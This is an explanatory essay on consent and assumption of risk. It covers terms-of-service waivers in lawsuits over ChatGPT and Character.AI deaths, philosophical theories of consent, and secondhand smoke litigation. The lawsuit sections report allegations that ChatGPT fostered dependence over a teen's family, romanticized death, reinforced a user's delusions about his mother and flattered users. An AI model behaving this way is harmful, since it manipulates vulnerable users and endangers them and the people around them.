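It makes sense to enforce contracts that people have not read, since otherwise anyone could escape a promise by refusing to read it. Clicking "I agree" can therefore bind a user who knows nothing about the danger. The informed-choice defense requires more, because a person must understand a risk to assume it.

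### Adam's age

Under section 6710 of California's Family Code, a minor can generally cancel a contract before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterward. If the minor dies in that period, the heirs or a personal representative can cancel it. So even if Adam's click created a contract, his parents may be able to cancel it.

OpenAI could respond that people should not be able to benefit from a service and then reject its terms. A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in *C.M.D. v. Facebook* (2015), reasoning that teenagers who kept using Facebook after suing it had shown that they did not want to cancel their agreement. Adam could not have kept using ChatGPT after suing, because he died before the lawsuit was filed.

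California courts have sometimes enforced waivers that parents signed for their children, but OpenAI says Adam's parents never gave permission. The lack of permission may help OpenAI argue that he was not an authorized user, but it makes it harder to argue that he gave up his right to sue.

### What a waiver can't cover

For adults, the main limit on these terms is section 1668 of California's Civil Code, which invalidates contracts that exempt people from responsibility for their own fraud, for willful injury to others or for breaking the law. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that the section also invalidates caps on damages for willful injury. OpenAI's $100 cap would not protect the company if a jury found that it had deliberately harmed someone.

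A waiver of ordinary negligence is sometimes valid. The leading case, *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), concerned a patient who had to sign a release before a hospital would admit him. The California Supreme Court refused to enforce it and listed six signs that a waiver affects the public interest too much to be valid:

- The business is of a kind generally thought suitable for public regulation.
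- It provides a service of great importance to the public, often a practical necessity.
- It offers the service to any member of the public, or to anyone who meets certain standards.
- It has much more bargaining power than the customer.
- It uses a standard contract and does not let customers pay more for protection against its negligence.
- The customer is under its control and exposed to its carelessness.

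A court can reject a waiver even if not all six factors are present. Some of them count against OpenAI, which offers ChatGPT to nearly everyone on terms that nobody can negotiate and does not sell an upgrade that restores the right to sue. Legislatures have also begun to regulate chatbots. But many people could manage without ChatGPT or use a competitor, and a user can close the window at any time, unlike a patient under anesthesia. California courts usually enforce waivers by gyms and scuba schools, and OpenAI would presumably argue that its product is closer to these than to a hospital. That argument is plausible for someone who uses ChatGPT to write poems for fun, but less so for a student whose school expects its use or a person who treats it as a therapist.

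Even a valid waiver has limits. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), a case about a disabled girl who drowned at a summer camp, the California Supreme Court held that a release could not cover gross negligence, meaning an extreme departure from ordinary care. Sellers' disclaimers also do not usually defeat strict liability for defective consumer products. This gives OpenAI a strong reason to argue, as it has in the California cases, that ChatGPT is a service and not a product.

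### Are the parents bound?

In their *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines sue OpenAI "individually and as successors-in-interest" to their son, Adam. As his successors, they bring the claims he would have had if he had lived, so OpenAI can use any defense that would have worked against him. As individuals, they sue for what they lost through his death, and that loss did not depend on their accepting ChatGPT's terms.

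A release signed by someone who later dies can still defeat their family's wrongful death claim. In *Madison v. Superior Court* (1988), the parents of a young man who drowned during a scuba course sued for his wrongful death. A California appeals court held that he could not sign away his parents' claim, but that his release had removed the school's duty to be careful toward him, so there was no negligence for them to sue over. If Adam had been an adult and the waiver were valid, OpenAI could make the same argument.

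No court appears to have decided yet whether a chatbot company's terms bar a claim over death or injury, and legislators may act first. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would restrict contract terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability for harm from AI products. Under a New York bill, S7263, a company whose chatbot gives advice reserved for licensed professionals could not disclaim liability merely by telling users that they are talking to a machine.

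### *Garcia* and the California cases

Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI app, made different arguments in the first prominent suit over a chatbot user's suicide. Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had formed an intense attachment to one of the app's characters. *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of university slides, quotes the company's main arguments that the First Amendment protected the conversations and that product liability law did not apply to a service or to ideas.

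In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. According to Futurism, she was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, although she dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes a passage in which she treated the app as a product where Garcia blamed its design, but not where Garcia blamed the ideas it expressed.

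The defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided who was responsible. But terms of service can matter even without a ruling on fault. Another mother told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that Character.AI had forced her into arbitration, a private alternative to court, by citing a contract her son had supposedly accepted at 15. She said the contract capped the company's liability at $100. The company denied ever asserting that limit in her case.

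The suits against OpenAI are more likely to produce a ruling. On February 3, Judge Stephen Murphy combined twelve of them into Proceeding No. 5431, over the Raines' opposition, and paused them until a coordination judge took over (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). By December 1, the proceeding contained 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

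One of the newer suits concerns Mathias Habib, a fifteen-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. He had used ChatGPT since 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about his faith. According to the complaint, the conversations became darker after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, and ChatGPT later romanticized death. His father said, "If my son knew that there was a risk, he wouldn't have touched it."

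### Can a user know the risk?

OpenAI's best reply to such parents is that people have a fair idea of what they are using. ChatGPT displays a notice that it can make mistakes, and by 2026 newspapers had reported for years on false answers and on users who became attached to chatbots. This argument is strong against an adult who copies a made-up court case into a legal brief, but much weaker for the harms in the California cases.

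One difficulty is that a company can alter a chatbot overnight, whereas a cigarette brand stays much the same from month to month. eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen's Death* describes the Raines' claim that earlier versions refused to discuss self-harm and later ones tried to comfort the user and keep him talking. In September 2025 Altman said that ChatGPT would no longer discuss suicide with minors, and a month later announced that the company was relaxing other mental health restrictions. OpenAI can fairly say it changes the product mostly to make it safer. But a user who formed an accurate opinion of ChatGPT in the spring may be wrong about it by the fall, and he does not learn what has changed by accepting the terms again.

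ChatGPT also adapts to each user. The petition to coordinate the California cases attributes harm to humanlike mannerisms, constant availability, a tendency to agree with the user's emotions, and a memory that stores intimate details. If the product behaves differently as a conversation develops, a user's own experience is a poor guide to how it will behave later. Fifty short, sensible exchanges about homework give a user good reason to trust the product, but they are weak evidence of what it will produce after hours of talk about despair.

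Reliance makes the problem worse, because users may ask the chatbot itself what to do. When Adam compared ChatGPT with his brother, it replied with a message suggesting that his brother knew only part of him while ChatGPT had seen everything, and ending, "Still listening. Still your friend." PolitiFact quotes the reply from court records and dates it to seven months before his death. OpenAI's terms included an instruction not to rely on the output as the only source of truth, but Adam was far more likely to have read ChatGPT's reply, which invited him to trust the chatbot over his family.

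Some of the plaintiffs also allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions. If so, the product damaged the judgment a user needed to recognize the danger and stop. As with addiction, a defender could answer that the user accepted this risk while still well, but only if he had some idea that a chatbot could have this effect.

OpenAI will have unusually good evidence about what its users knew. Rose Cipollone's opponents had to reconstruct her beliefs from her family's testimony decades later, but chat logs record what a user asked, what warnings appeared and how he responded. In some cases the logs may show that an adult understood ChatGPT was flattering him and carried on anyway, but they will also show what ChatGPT wrote to him at the time.

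### The states sue

Ten states sued OpenAI between June and October 2026. Florida was first, and its attorney general's office also wants to hold Altman personally liable. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. Texas followed on October 23, accusing the company of releasing a chatbot that often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

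*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight suits filed on October 14 mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without good reason that its products were safe. The suits' examples of unsafe behavior include encouraging suicide and violence, giving dangerous medical advice, and giving bad tax advice. The states also say that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent and designed its models to flatter users and make them dependent. Iowa has a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

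OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). The states suing OpenAI have not yet proved their allegations.

As in the states' suits against Meta, a user's waiver does not bind a state that enforces its own consumer protection law. OpenAI may still cite its terms as evidence that it told users the truth about ChatGPT's limits. But the states also accuse OpenAI of falsely presenting ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". If it did, a warning in the terms against relying on the output would not necessarily correct that impression, because courts generally judge advertising by its overall effect on consumers, and few consumers read the terms.

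### Suits by people who accepted no terms

Some plaintiffs say that another person's use of ChatGPT harmed them. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. ChatGPT allegedly told him that she was spying on him and had tried to kill him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Her estate's suit is one of the coordinated California cases. In April 2026, a federal judge also refused to halt a related case, as Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports.

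If Soelberg's estate sues, OpenAI can at least argue that he accepted its terms and ignored its warnings. It cannot make that argument about his mother, because he had no authority to accept the danger for her and nothing suggests that she knew what ChatGPT was telling him.

The financial harm can also fall on people other than the user. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in March 2026 over someone's use of ChatGPT to conduct a lawsuit without a lawyer. Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of abuse of process, interfering with a contract and practicing law without a license.

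Either one or two women have sued OpenAI over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University; news reports describe the filings differently. OpenAI's defense in these cases concerns what it knew and what it owed to strangers.

In a suit over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI told a federal court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A widow who says ChatGPT helped him plan the attack has argued that the First Amendment does not protect the company, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports.

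OpenAI has a reasonable point about duty, because American law generally does not require anyone to protect strangers from another person's crime. The California Supreme Court made an exception in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), holding that a therapist may have to protect a person whom a patient threatens. OpenAI is not a therapist, and it would have to search an enormous number of conversations to find the few that precede a shooting. But the plaintiffs also allege that its product helped with the crime, and a company can owe more care to people its own product endangers. The plaintiffs would still have to prove that the help made a difference. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal post, predicts that such cases will depend largely on causation.

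OpenAI can less plausibly claim ignorance once someone has warned it. In April 2026 a woman sued the company anonymously, saying that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to stalk her and would do so again after his release from a mental health facility. A San Francisco judge kept his account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI said it had suspended the account on April 8, when it first learned of the situation. Her lawyer said the company had refused to act for months.

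## How much moral force does a consumer's consent carry?

A court may hold a ChatGPT user to terms he never read, but that doesn't settle whether he has a fair moral complaint against the company. Some philosophers think this depends on whether he gave up his claim at some point, while others ask whether he had a fair chance to avoid the harm. They also disagree about whether the state may protect him from a choice that was truly his own.

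### Mill on buyers and sellers

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force on a competent adult only to prevent harm to other people. The adult's own good, "either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant", though others may argue with him or beg him to stop. They may also seize a man about to cross an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because he does not want to fall into the river. But if he knows about the danger, they must let him decide whether to cross.

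This principle is useful to companies that sell hazardous products, but Mill meant it to protect the person taking the risk. He objected to bans on goods on behalf of the buyer, not the seller. He regarded trade as a social act that society may regulate. The state could make a seller label a poison, for example, since the buyer "cannot wish not to know" what it is.

He was also uneasy about people who make a living from other people's excesses. He thought society had to tolerate gambling but could not decide whether a person should be free to keep a gambling house. He called liquor sellers' interest in promoting drunkenness "a real evil" and thought it justified restrictions on them that would otherwise violate liberty.

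### Consent as a waiver

In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg (1986) turned Mill's principle into a detailed theory of consent. He distinguished harming a person, which means setting back her interests, from wronging her, which means violating her rights. A boxer who breaks his opponent's nose in a fair fight has harmed him but not wronged him. On this view, consent works as a waiver. By agreeing to fight, the opponent gave up a claim he would otherwise have had.

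A waiver counts only if the person gave it voluntarily, but Feinberg saw that hardly anyone makes a perfectly voluntary choice, with full information and no pressure, passion or fatigue. Requiring some of these conditions would be absurd, since a headache may cloud a person's judgment without invalidating her decision to take an aspirin. He therefore asked whether a choice is "voluntary enough", and raised the standard as the harm becomes more serious, more likely or harder to reverse. Nobody needs to intervene when a man mistakes cherry jam for strawberry, but if he is about to put arsenic on his eggs, a bystander should stop him and find out whether he knows what it is.

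Feinberg's example of a choice that may be irreversible in practice was starting an addictive drug. The user has to know how the addiction is likely to develop, but even that may not be enough if he has only a "dim cognitive awareness" of the danger and does not take it to heart. Feinberg suggested that talking to advanced addicts might help.

Many of the young smokers in Slovic's Oregon survey would probably fail this test. Yet Feinberg thought many normal, rational people smoke voluntarily. He wanted the state to confront smokers constantly with the medical facts, and thought it might also tax cigarettes, but he opposed a ban. By his own standard, this conclusion is much easier to defend for an adult who takes up smoking after watching a relative die of lung cancer than for a fifteen-year-old who expects to quit after school.

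Richard Arneson complained in *Mill versus Paternalism* that an earlier version of Feinberg's theory heavily qualified Mill's absolute ban on paternalism, because if every factual mistake makes a choice involuntary, the state can interfere with a great many choices. Feinberg replied that preventing a man from unknowingly poisoning himself does not override his will, since he never chose to eat poison. But he agreed that people have a right to make unwise choices, even ones based on values that others find bizarre.

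### Having a choice without agreeing to anything

Suppose a woman smokes for twenty years. Every pack carries a clear warning, and she knows what it says. She never signs anything, never tells anyone that she accepts the risk, and never considers whether she might have a claim against the company. If she gets lung cancer, has she waived that claim?

The only act by which a smoker could have waived her complaints is buying the cigarettes, and buying a product does not normally mean giving up the right to complain about it. A company that says she implicitly accepted the risk is describing a decision she never consciously made.

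The philosopher T. M. Scanlon avoids this difficulty. In *The Significance of Choice* (1988), he argues that people have good reasons to want some outcomes to depend on their choices. A diner usually gets a meal she likes better if she orders it herself. A husband wants to choose his wife's anniversary present because the gift then expresses his feelings. People may also want to choose for themselves because being denied a choice would mark them as incompetent.

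Having a choice about a danger is valuable mainly because it helps people protect themselves. Scanlon (2013) writes in *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* that "we don't value having the opportunity to choose cancer." People want warnings because warnings make cancer easier to avoid. A person who had this protection has less reason to complain if she is harmed anyway, even if she never agreed to bear the loss.

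Scanlon gives the example of a gym that is closing and tells its members to collect their belongings by April 1. One member means to fetch his shoes and tennis racquet but forgets, and the gym gives them to charity. He never decided to give them up, but he has no fair complaint because the gym gave him a good chance to collect them.

In a more serious example, Scanlon imagines that a town has to move hazardous waste. Officials put up fences, post guards and warn everyone to stay indoors, but some people still breathe the fumes and injure their lungs:

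- One man never hears the warnings and goes for his usual walk.
- A curious woman hears them, sneaks past the guards and climbs the fence.
- Another woman carefully decides that finishing an outdoor project is worth the risk.
- Another man hears the warnings but forgets, and exercises in his yard as the trucks go by.

Scanlon thinks the two women have no complaint against the town because it had given them a good opportunity to avoid the risk, not because they chose to take it. The forgetful man had the same opportunity, so he is also responsible for his injury, although he never chose to take the risk. The man who never heard the warnings did not really have a choice, but he still can't blame the town if it did everything it reasonably could to reach him.

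Under this theory, the company does not have to find a moment when the woman who smoked agreed, but it does have to show much more about the situation in which she chose. Scanlon says that after a warning "the question remains whether it is enough". The answer depends on how old she was when she started, how hard it was to stop, what claims she saw in advertisements, and whether the company could easily have made the cigarettes safer. If these conditions were bad, her voluntary choice does not settle the matter.

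### Should the state override smokers' choices?

Robert Goodin argued in *No Smoking* (1989) that a smoker does not consent to the danger merely by having heard of it. She has to understand and appreciate what it means for her. Addiction weakens her later decisions to keep smoking, and she probably became addicted before she was old enough to consent. Many smokers also wish they did not want cigarettes, so a restriction may serve a preference they rank higher. Pope (2000), in *Balancing Public Health Against Individual Liberty*, summarizes Goodin as defending limits on smoking to protect other people and, in some circumstances, smokers themselves.

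Goodin argues that most smokers have not met the conditions for consent, which leaves the principle itself intact. His objections therefore have little force against a well-informed woman who started smoking at thirty and is glad she did.

In *Against Autonomy* (2013), Sarah Conly argues that people reason so badly about some decisions that respecting their choices defeats their own goals. She would allow the state to ban an activity if it conflicts with people's long-term aims, if the ban would work, if it would do more good than harm, and if no less burdensome measure would work as well. She thinks a ban on cigarettes meets these tests. Most smokers want long and healthy lives, and in her view smoking is a bad way to get what they want.

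Grill and Voigt (2015) also argue for a ban. In a passage quoted by BioEdge, they say it would reduce inequality, because disadvantaged people would gain most, and would respect the autonomy of the roughly one-third of smokers who want a ban. They admit it would interfere with some reasonably autonomous choices, but think the health benefits are large enough to justify this.

Feinberg replies to this kind of argument that an unreasonable choice can still be voluntary. Some people prefer a short, exciting life to a long, careful one, and they may hold that preference for decades without regret. A ban implies that their judgment of what is worthwhile is worse than the state's. The Cato Institute's *Do Smokers Have Rights* cites Viscusi's finding that smokers also take more risks in other parts of life as evidence that smoking reflects a general attitude to risk rather than enslavement to nicotine.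 The sociologist Anne Wortham, herself a smoker, told *Reason* that talk of addiction implies smokers "can't even talk about their own likes and dislikes".

These replies are persuasive when the smoker is content. Conly can say that such a smoker would be better off without cigarettes, but only by ranking the smoker's health above her pleasure more confidently than the smoker does herself. The risk-taking that the Cato writer describes is weaker evidence, because a person can enjoy risks and still be addicted.

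The smokers who want a ban are harder for opponents of paternalism to answer. Feinberg allows people to invite coercion in advance, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. But Odysseus asked only for himself to be restrained, while a ban would also restrict the other two-thirds of smokers. A smoker could instead ask shops not to sell to her, much as Graham Calvert asked William Hill to refuse his bets. That would respect her wishes without restricting other smokers, though she could easily go to another shop unless all of them took part.

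### Choosing under fair conditions

Avihay Dorfman, a law professor at Tel Aviv University, thinks critics of the assumption of risk doctrine have been too quick to discard it. In *Assumption of Risk, After All* (2014), he imagines marathon organizers who carelessly hold the race during a heat wave. An inexperienced runner who trusts them and collapses has a good claim, but an Olympic runner who knows exactly how dangerous the heat is and runs anyway does not. She may even have a sensible reason to run, such as testing a drug that protects people from heat. Dorfman thinks her claim fails because the decision was hers, and denying this would fail to respect her as a free person.

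Critics such as the law professor Stephen Sugarman object that agreeing to risk an injury is different from agreeing to pay for it. Dorfman answers that by knowingly accepting the organizers' carelessness, the runner releases them from their duty to be careful toward her. Without that duty, they have not wronged her, so they owe her no compensation. But this comes close to assuming what he needs to prove, since the critics deny that she released the organizers just by running.

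Dorfman's more important claim is that even a deliberate choice shifts responsibility only if made under fair conditions. In *Lamson v. American Axe & Tool Co.* (1900), a worker complained that hatchets might fall on him from a rack. His employer told him to use the rack or leave. He stayed, a hatchet fell on him, and Chief Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes ruled that he could not recover damages. Dorfman accepts that the worker chose to stay, but thinks it was unfair to make him bear the loss if he had no other reasonable way of earning a living.

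The test for consent is stricter for necessities such as work, food and winter heating than for skiing. It also depends on whether the person had affordable alternatives. People who take a risk for its own sake are an exception, because they want the danger.

Dorfman applies this to junk food. A rich man who eats it every day has plenty of other choices, while a poor woman may live in a "food desert", with fast-food restaurants nearby but no affordable supermarket. Both know what they are eating, but it is less fair to hold her fully responsible.

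But it doesn't follow that the restaurant should pay. It did not close the supermarkets or cut the bus routes, and Dorfman himself makes the state responsible for providing a fair starting point. His argument shows that the woman should not bear the whole loss, but a claim against the restaurant needs a further reason, such as advertising that exploited her lack of choices. Voigt (2010) discusses such factors in *Smoking and social justice*. Disadvantaged people smoke more, and she argues that targeted advertising and unequal access to information limit how far their choices can justify the resulting inequality.

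Some people will find it insulting to say that poverty weakens consent, as if poor people could not make up their own minds. An example from Feinberg helps to answer this objection. A prisoner has served nine years of a fifty-year sentence. Officials offer to release him after one more year if he spends it as a subject in a dangerous medical experiment, and he accepts. Compared with a free man's choices, his is hardly voluntary. But if we take his imprisonment as given, he may have chosen calmly and well. Feinberg thinks the right comparison depends on why we are asking.

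In deciding whether to let the prisoner accept, his actual situation matters most, because a refusal might only leave him worse off. But if he is injured and the officials cite his consent to avoid paying him, they should not be able to ignore the prison sentence that made their offer so attractive. Similarly, a poor woman should be free to buy the cheapest food she can find, but a company that deliberately exploits her lack of alternatives should not be able to use her purchase as a complete defense.

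### Her risk and the company's product

Even if a consumer is free to take a risk, the company's decision to sell the product in a particular way needs its own argument. For example, someone who sells tickets to a frozen lake should mark the thin ice, even if visitors are free to walk across it.

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin blurs these claims in *Paternalism*, where his list of rules that people justify on paternalistic grounds includes not allowing assumption of risk as a defense. Some people may justify the rule that way. But a court that rejects the defense does not stop anyone from buying the product, and it may reject the defense because the seller behaved badly.

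Feinberg's theory can hide the gap too. He classifies smoking with mountain climbing, as something a person does to herself, and surgery as something another person does to her with her consent. That makes sense when the question is whether the state may stop her from smoking. But smoking differs from climbing in that cigarette companies chose the nicotine level, the filter and the advertisements, whereas no one designs a mountain to keep climbers coming back. Feinberg notes that supplying someone with tools or help can come close to acting jointly with them.

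### The one-cent part

Suppose a company sells 10 million portable heaters at $20 each, and one buyer in 10,000 suffers a serious burn. A one-cent part would prevent half of these burns without making the heater work less well, but the company leaves it out. Fitting the part to every heater would cost $100,000 and prevent 500 of the 1,000 burns, or $200 per burn prevented.

The box states the risk accurately, and one buyer has also read about the missing part. No other company sells a heater that includes it. She buys the heater, and it burns her badly. The theories lead to different conclusions:

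- Mill would leave her free to buy the heater. He could also accept a law requiring the part, because it would restrict the seller without making heaters hard to get.
- Feinberg would ask whether her choice was voluntary enough for a risk of this size. If it was, the company has not wronged her, even though it could have protected her for a cent.
- Goodin's objections to smokers' consent mostly don't apply, because she is an adult who understands the danger and is not addicted to heaters.
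- Conly would require the part whether or not the buyer consented, since it serves her own goals at almost no cost.
- Scanlon would probably let her complain. He thinks people can reasonably reject rules that make them choose under very bad conditions that "could be improved without great cost to others".
- Dorfman, who does not discuss product liability, would presumably ask why she bought it. If she needed it to heat her home in winter, she did not assume the whole risk. If she wanted it for occasional parties on her patio, she may have.

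Now suppose she knows that a heater with the part is on the same shelf for one cent more. Feinberg, Scanlon and Dorfman could then agree that she has little complaint, because she could easily have avoided the extra danger. If she did not know about the safer heater, Feinberg would consider her choice less voluntary.

Scanlon's answer is the most convincing when no safer heater is for sale. The buyer accepted the danger to get a warm room, but she got nothing in return for the half of the danger that the company could have removed, and nobody offered her the choice of paying a cent to avoid it.

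Competition is a poor way to find out whether buyers want the part, though the company could reply that a competitor would sell it if they did. The part lowers each buyer's risk by only one in 20,000, which few people would notice when comparing heaters. Almost anyone would pay a cent for that reduction if someone explained it, since refusing would mean that avoiding a serious burn was worth less than $200 to them.

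A better reply is that most real products differ from this heater. Taking the alcohol out of whiskey would make it safer, but it would no longer be what the customer wanted. A company also can't make every possible improvement, because the cost of thousands of one-cent parts would add up. The heater example supports a duty to remove a danger only when doing so is cheap and leaves the product just as good for its users.

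Some real changes may meet that test. For example, a slot machine could stop playing winning sounds after a loss. A casino might object that it would lose a lot of revenue, but if that revenue comes from players who wrongly think they are winning, those players should not have to accept the sounds to protect it.

### What full consent would excuse

Suppose a woman starts smoking at thirty-five. She has read the statistics and nursed an uncle through lung cancer. She knows she may never manage to quit. She can afford other pleasures, and she thinks cigarettes are worth the danger. Such people are probably rare, but some exist. If she gets cancer, the company has not wronged her merely by selling her cigarettes, and she has no good claim to compensation for a danger the company could not have removed. Her consent is also a strong reason for the state to leave her alone, though Conly would still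 support a ban.

A smoker's consent to the danger of smoking does not excuse the company's lies to other people, who may have believed its denials. It also does not cover extra danger that the company could have removed cheaply without spoiling the cigarette, unless she knew about that danger and could have bought a safer brand.

The most difficult case is a company that profits from its customers' weakness without lying to them. Feinberg took up part of this problem in the last volume of his work, where he asked whether the law may prevent wrongful gain from exploitation even when there is no proper victim. A contented smoker is not a victim. But if the company designs its cigarettes to keep customers who are trying to quit, it needs a justification for what it does to them other than the contented smoker's consent.

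## What happens to the defense when the risk falls on non-users?

A woman who takes up smoking at thirty-five, knowing the danger, can accept the risk to her own lungs but not to her husband's. If he has never smoked but breathes her smoke at home, he is a non-user, meaning someone exposed to a product's risk without buying or using the product or agreeing to the risk. The defense's fourth condition requires that the risk fell on the consumer, so her consent cannot be used to defend the harm to him.

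In 1978 the Roper Organization, a polling firm, warned the tobacco industry that people might see what a smoker does to himself as his own business, but not what he does to a non-smoker. At the time, there was still little evidence that other people's smoke caused serious disease.

### Married to a smoker

In January 1981, Takeshi Hirayama, an epidemiologist in Tokyo, published evidence that smoking could harm non-smokers. In *Non-smoking wives of heavy smokers have a higher risk of lung cancer*, Hirayama (1981) followed 91,540 non-smoking wives aged 40 and over for 14 years. Interviewers had questioned husbands and wives separately at the start. Lung cancer killed 174 of the women. The annual lung cancer death rate was 8.7 per 100,000 among women whose husbands smoked rarely or never, 14.0 if the husband had quit or smoked up to 19 cigarettes a day, and 18.1 if he smoked 20 or more. The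 husbands' drinking made no clear difference, which suggests that generally unhealthy households do not fully explain the higher death rate among smokers' wives.

A husband's smoking is a crude measure of how much smoke his wife breathes, and some of the wives may have smoked without admitting it. Later studies confirmed the link but found a smaller effect. *Japanese Legacy Cohorts* (Akiba and Kinjo, 2020) cites a pooled estimate that secondhand smoke raises the risk of lung cancer by 28 percent.

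*Hirayama's work has stood the test of time* (Ong and Glantz, 2000) reports that the tobacco industry attacked Hirayama's study in advertisements that reached an estimated 80 percent of Americans. It also quotes a 1981 memorandum from Brown & Williamson's files recording that Hirayama was correct and that the industry's trade association knew it. *How the tobacco industry responded to an influential study* (Hong and Bero) describes the industry's attempts to produce a rival study. Deceiving non-smokers about secondhand smoke made them less likely to leave the room or ask the smoker to leave.

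By 1986 the surgeon general, C. Everett Koop, had concluded that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer. He wrote that smokers' right to smoke "ends where their behavior affects the health and well-being of others". The U.S. Surgeon General's *The Health Consequences of Involuntary Exposure to Tobacco Smoke* (2006) estimated that living with a smoker raises the risk of lung cancer by 20 to 30 percent and that secondhand smoke raises the risk of heart disease by 25 to 30 percent. It found no safe level of exposure. The Surgeon General's *Eliminating Tobacco-Related Disease and Death* (2024) attributes more than 19,000 American deaths a year to secondhand smoke.

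### Courtesy and accommodation

Tobacco companies could not argue that non-smokers had chosen to smoke, so they presented secondhand smoke as a problem of manners. In 1989 Philip Morris launched the Accommodation Program in Pittsburgh, which had just restricted smoking in public places. About 100 restaurants joined, and businesses could display a red and green sign that read "Smokers and Non-Smokers Welcome". A company vice president was pleased that anti-smoking campaigners found the program hard to criticize. According to *The so-called "Spanish model"*, Philip Morris later paid for similar programs abroad, including "Courtesy of Choice", whose public organizer was the hotel and restaurant trade.

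Courtesy is a sensible response to a bad smell but a poor one to a carcinogen, because it doesn't make the smoke less toxic. The programs also relied on separate sections and ventilation, but the 2006 report concluded that neither could eliminate the exposure.

A better argument for leaving the decision to restaurants is that a bar is private property and customers who dislike smoke can drink elsewhere, so everyone in the room has chosen to accept the risk. This may be true of the customers, but the waiter is there for eight hours a day because he needs the job. The claim that he accepted the smoke along with his wages is the same argument Chief Justice Shaw made about Farwell and the railroad.

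### The flight attendants

Flight attendants could not leave the cabin to avoid passengers' smoke. In 1991 Norma Broin, who had never smoked and had developed lung cancer, led a class action against the tobacco companies in Miami. The suit covered an estimated 60,000 non-smoking attendants, according to HHS's *History of Tobacco Product Litigation*. The attendants accused the companies of concealing the risks of secondhand smoke from the public and misinforming the airlines about them.

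The companies settled in October 1997, partway through the trial. They agreed to pay $300 million for a medical research foundation and $49 million to the attendants' lawyers, and to support a ban on smoking on flights to and from the United States. The attendants received nothing, and the companies admitted no wrongdoing, as The Spokesman-Review reported.

The attendants got an easier path to court. An attendant who sued individually had to prove only that smoke had caused her illness, as a judge confirmed in the case that Tobacco Control Laws' *French v. Philip Morris Inc* summarizes. A jury awarded Lynn French $5.5 million for chronic sinusitis. The judge cut this to $500,000, and an appeals court upheld the smaller sum, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Flight attendant's second-hand smoke award upheld*.

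### The car in the other lane

Courts had dealt with product injuries to non-users before the attendants sued. In March 1962 Sandra Elmore and her husband bought a new Rambler station wagon. She noticed it shimmied at 60 to 65 miles per hour, but her husband thought the problem too slight to take the car in. In April, after 2,751 miles, something under the car dropped onto the road and threw up sparks. The car swerved into the oncoming lane and hit Anna Waters's vehicle. An engineer thought the drive shaft had come loose because of bad metal or fastenings.

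Both women sued the manufacturer and the dealer. The second Restatement had made sellers strictly liable to users and consumers but had taken no position on bystanders. The California Supreme Court's *Elmore v. American Motors Corp.* (1969) extended strict liability to bystanders, reasoning that they need more protection than users because they cannot inspect the car or choose a reputable maker. The defense could have tried to use the car's shimmying against Elmore, but not against Waters, who had never been in the car.

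The ruling still requires the bystander to show that the product was defective, which limits its use against cigarettes and alcohol. The consumer expectations test in comment i makes little sense for a bystander, who is not consuming anything. But if a court applies the test anyway, the fact that a drinker ran someone over does not make the whiskey defective.

### Mississippi did not smoke

In May 1994 Mississippi sued the tobacco companies for the cost of treating its sick smokers. Mike Moore, the attorney general, told the Los Angeles Times (1996) that "the state of Mississippi didn't smoke cigarettes" but had to pay about $100 million a year for people who did.

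The states had to frame this claim carefully. An insurer that has paid someone's medical bills can usually sue whoever caused the injury, but, as FindLaw explains, the defendant can then use every argument that would have worked against the patient, including that he knew the risk and smoked anyway. Mississippi therefore sued for its own losses, arguing that the companies had profited while taxpayers paid for the damage. It filed in a court where a judge would decide the case without a jury. Florida changed its law in 1994 to remove the assumption of risk defense from such suits and to let the state prove causation with statistics.

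More than 40 attorneys general sued the tobacco companies. Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota settled separately, and the other 46 states joined the 1998 Master Settlement Agreement, which restricted marketing to young people. By 2021 the agreement had brought the states more than $126 billion, according to the attorneys general's association (NAAG, 2021).

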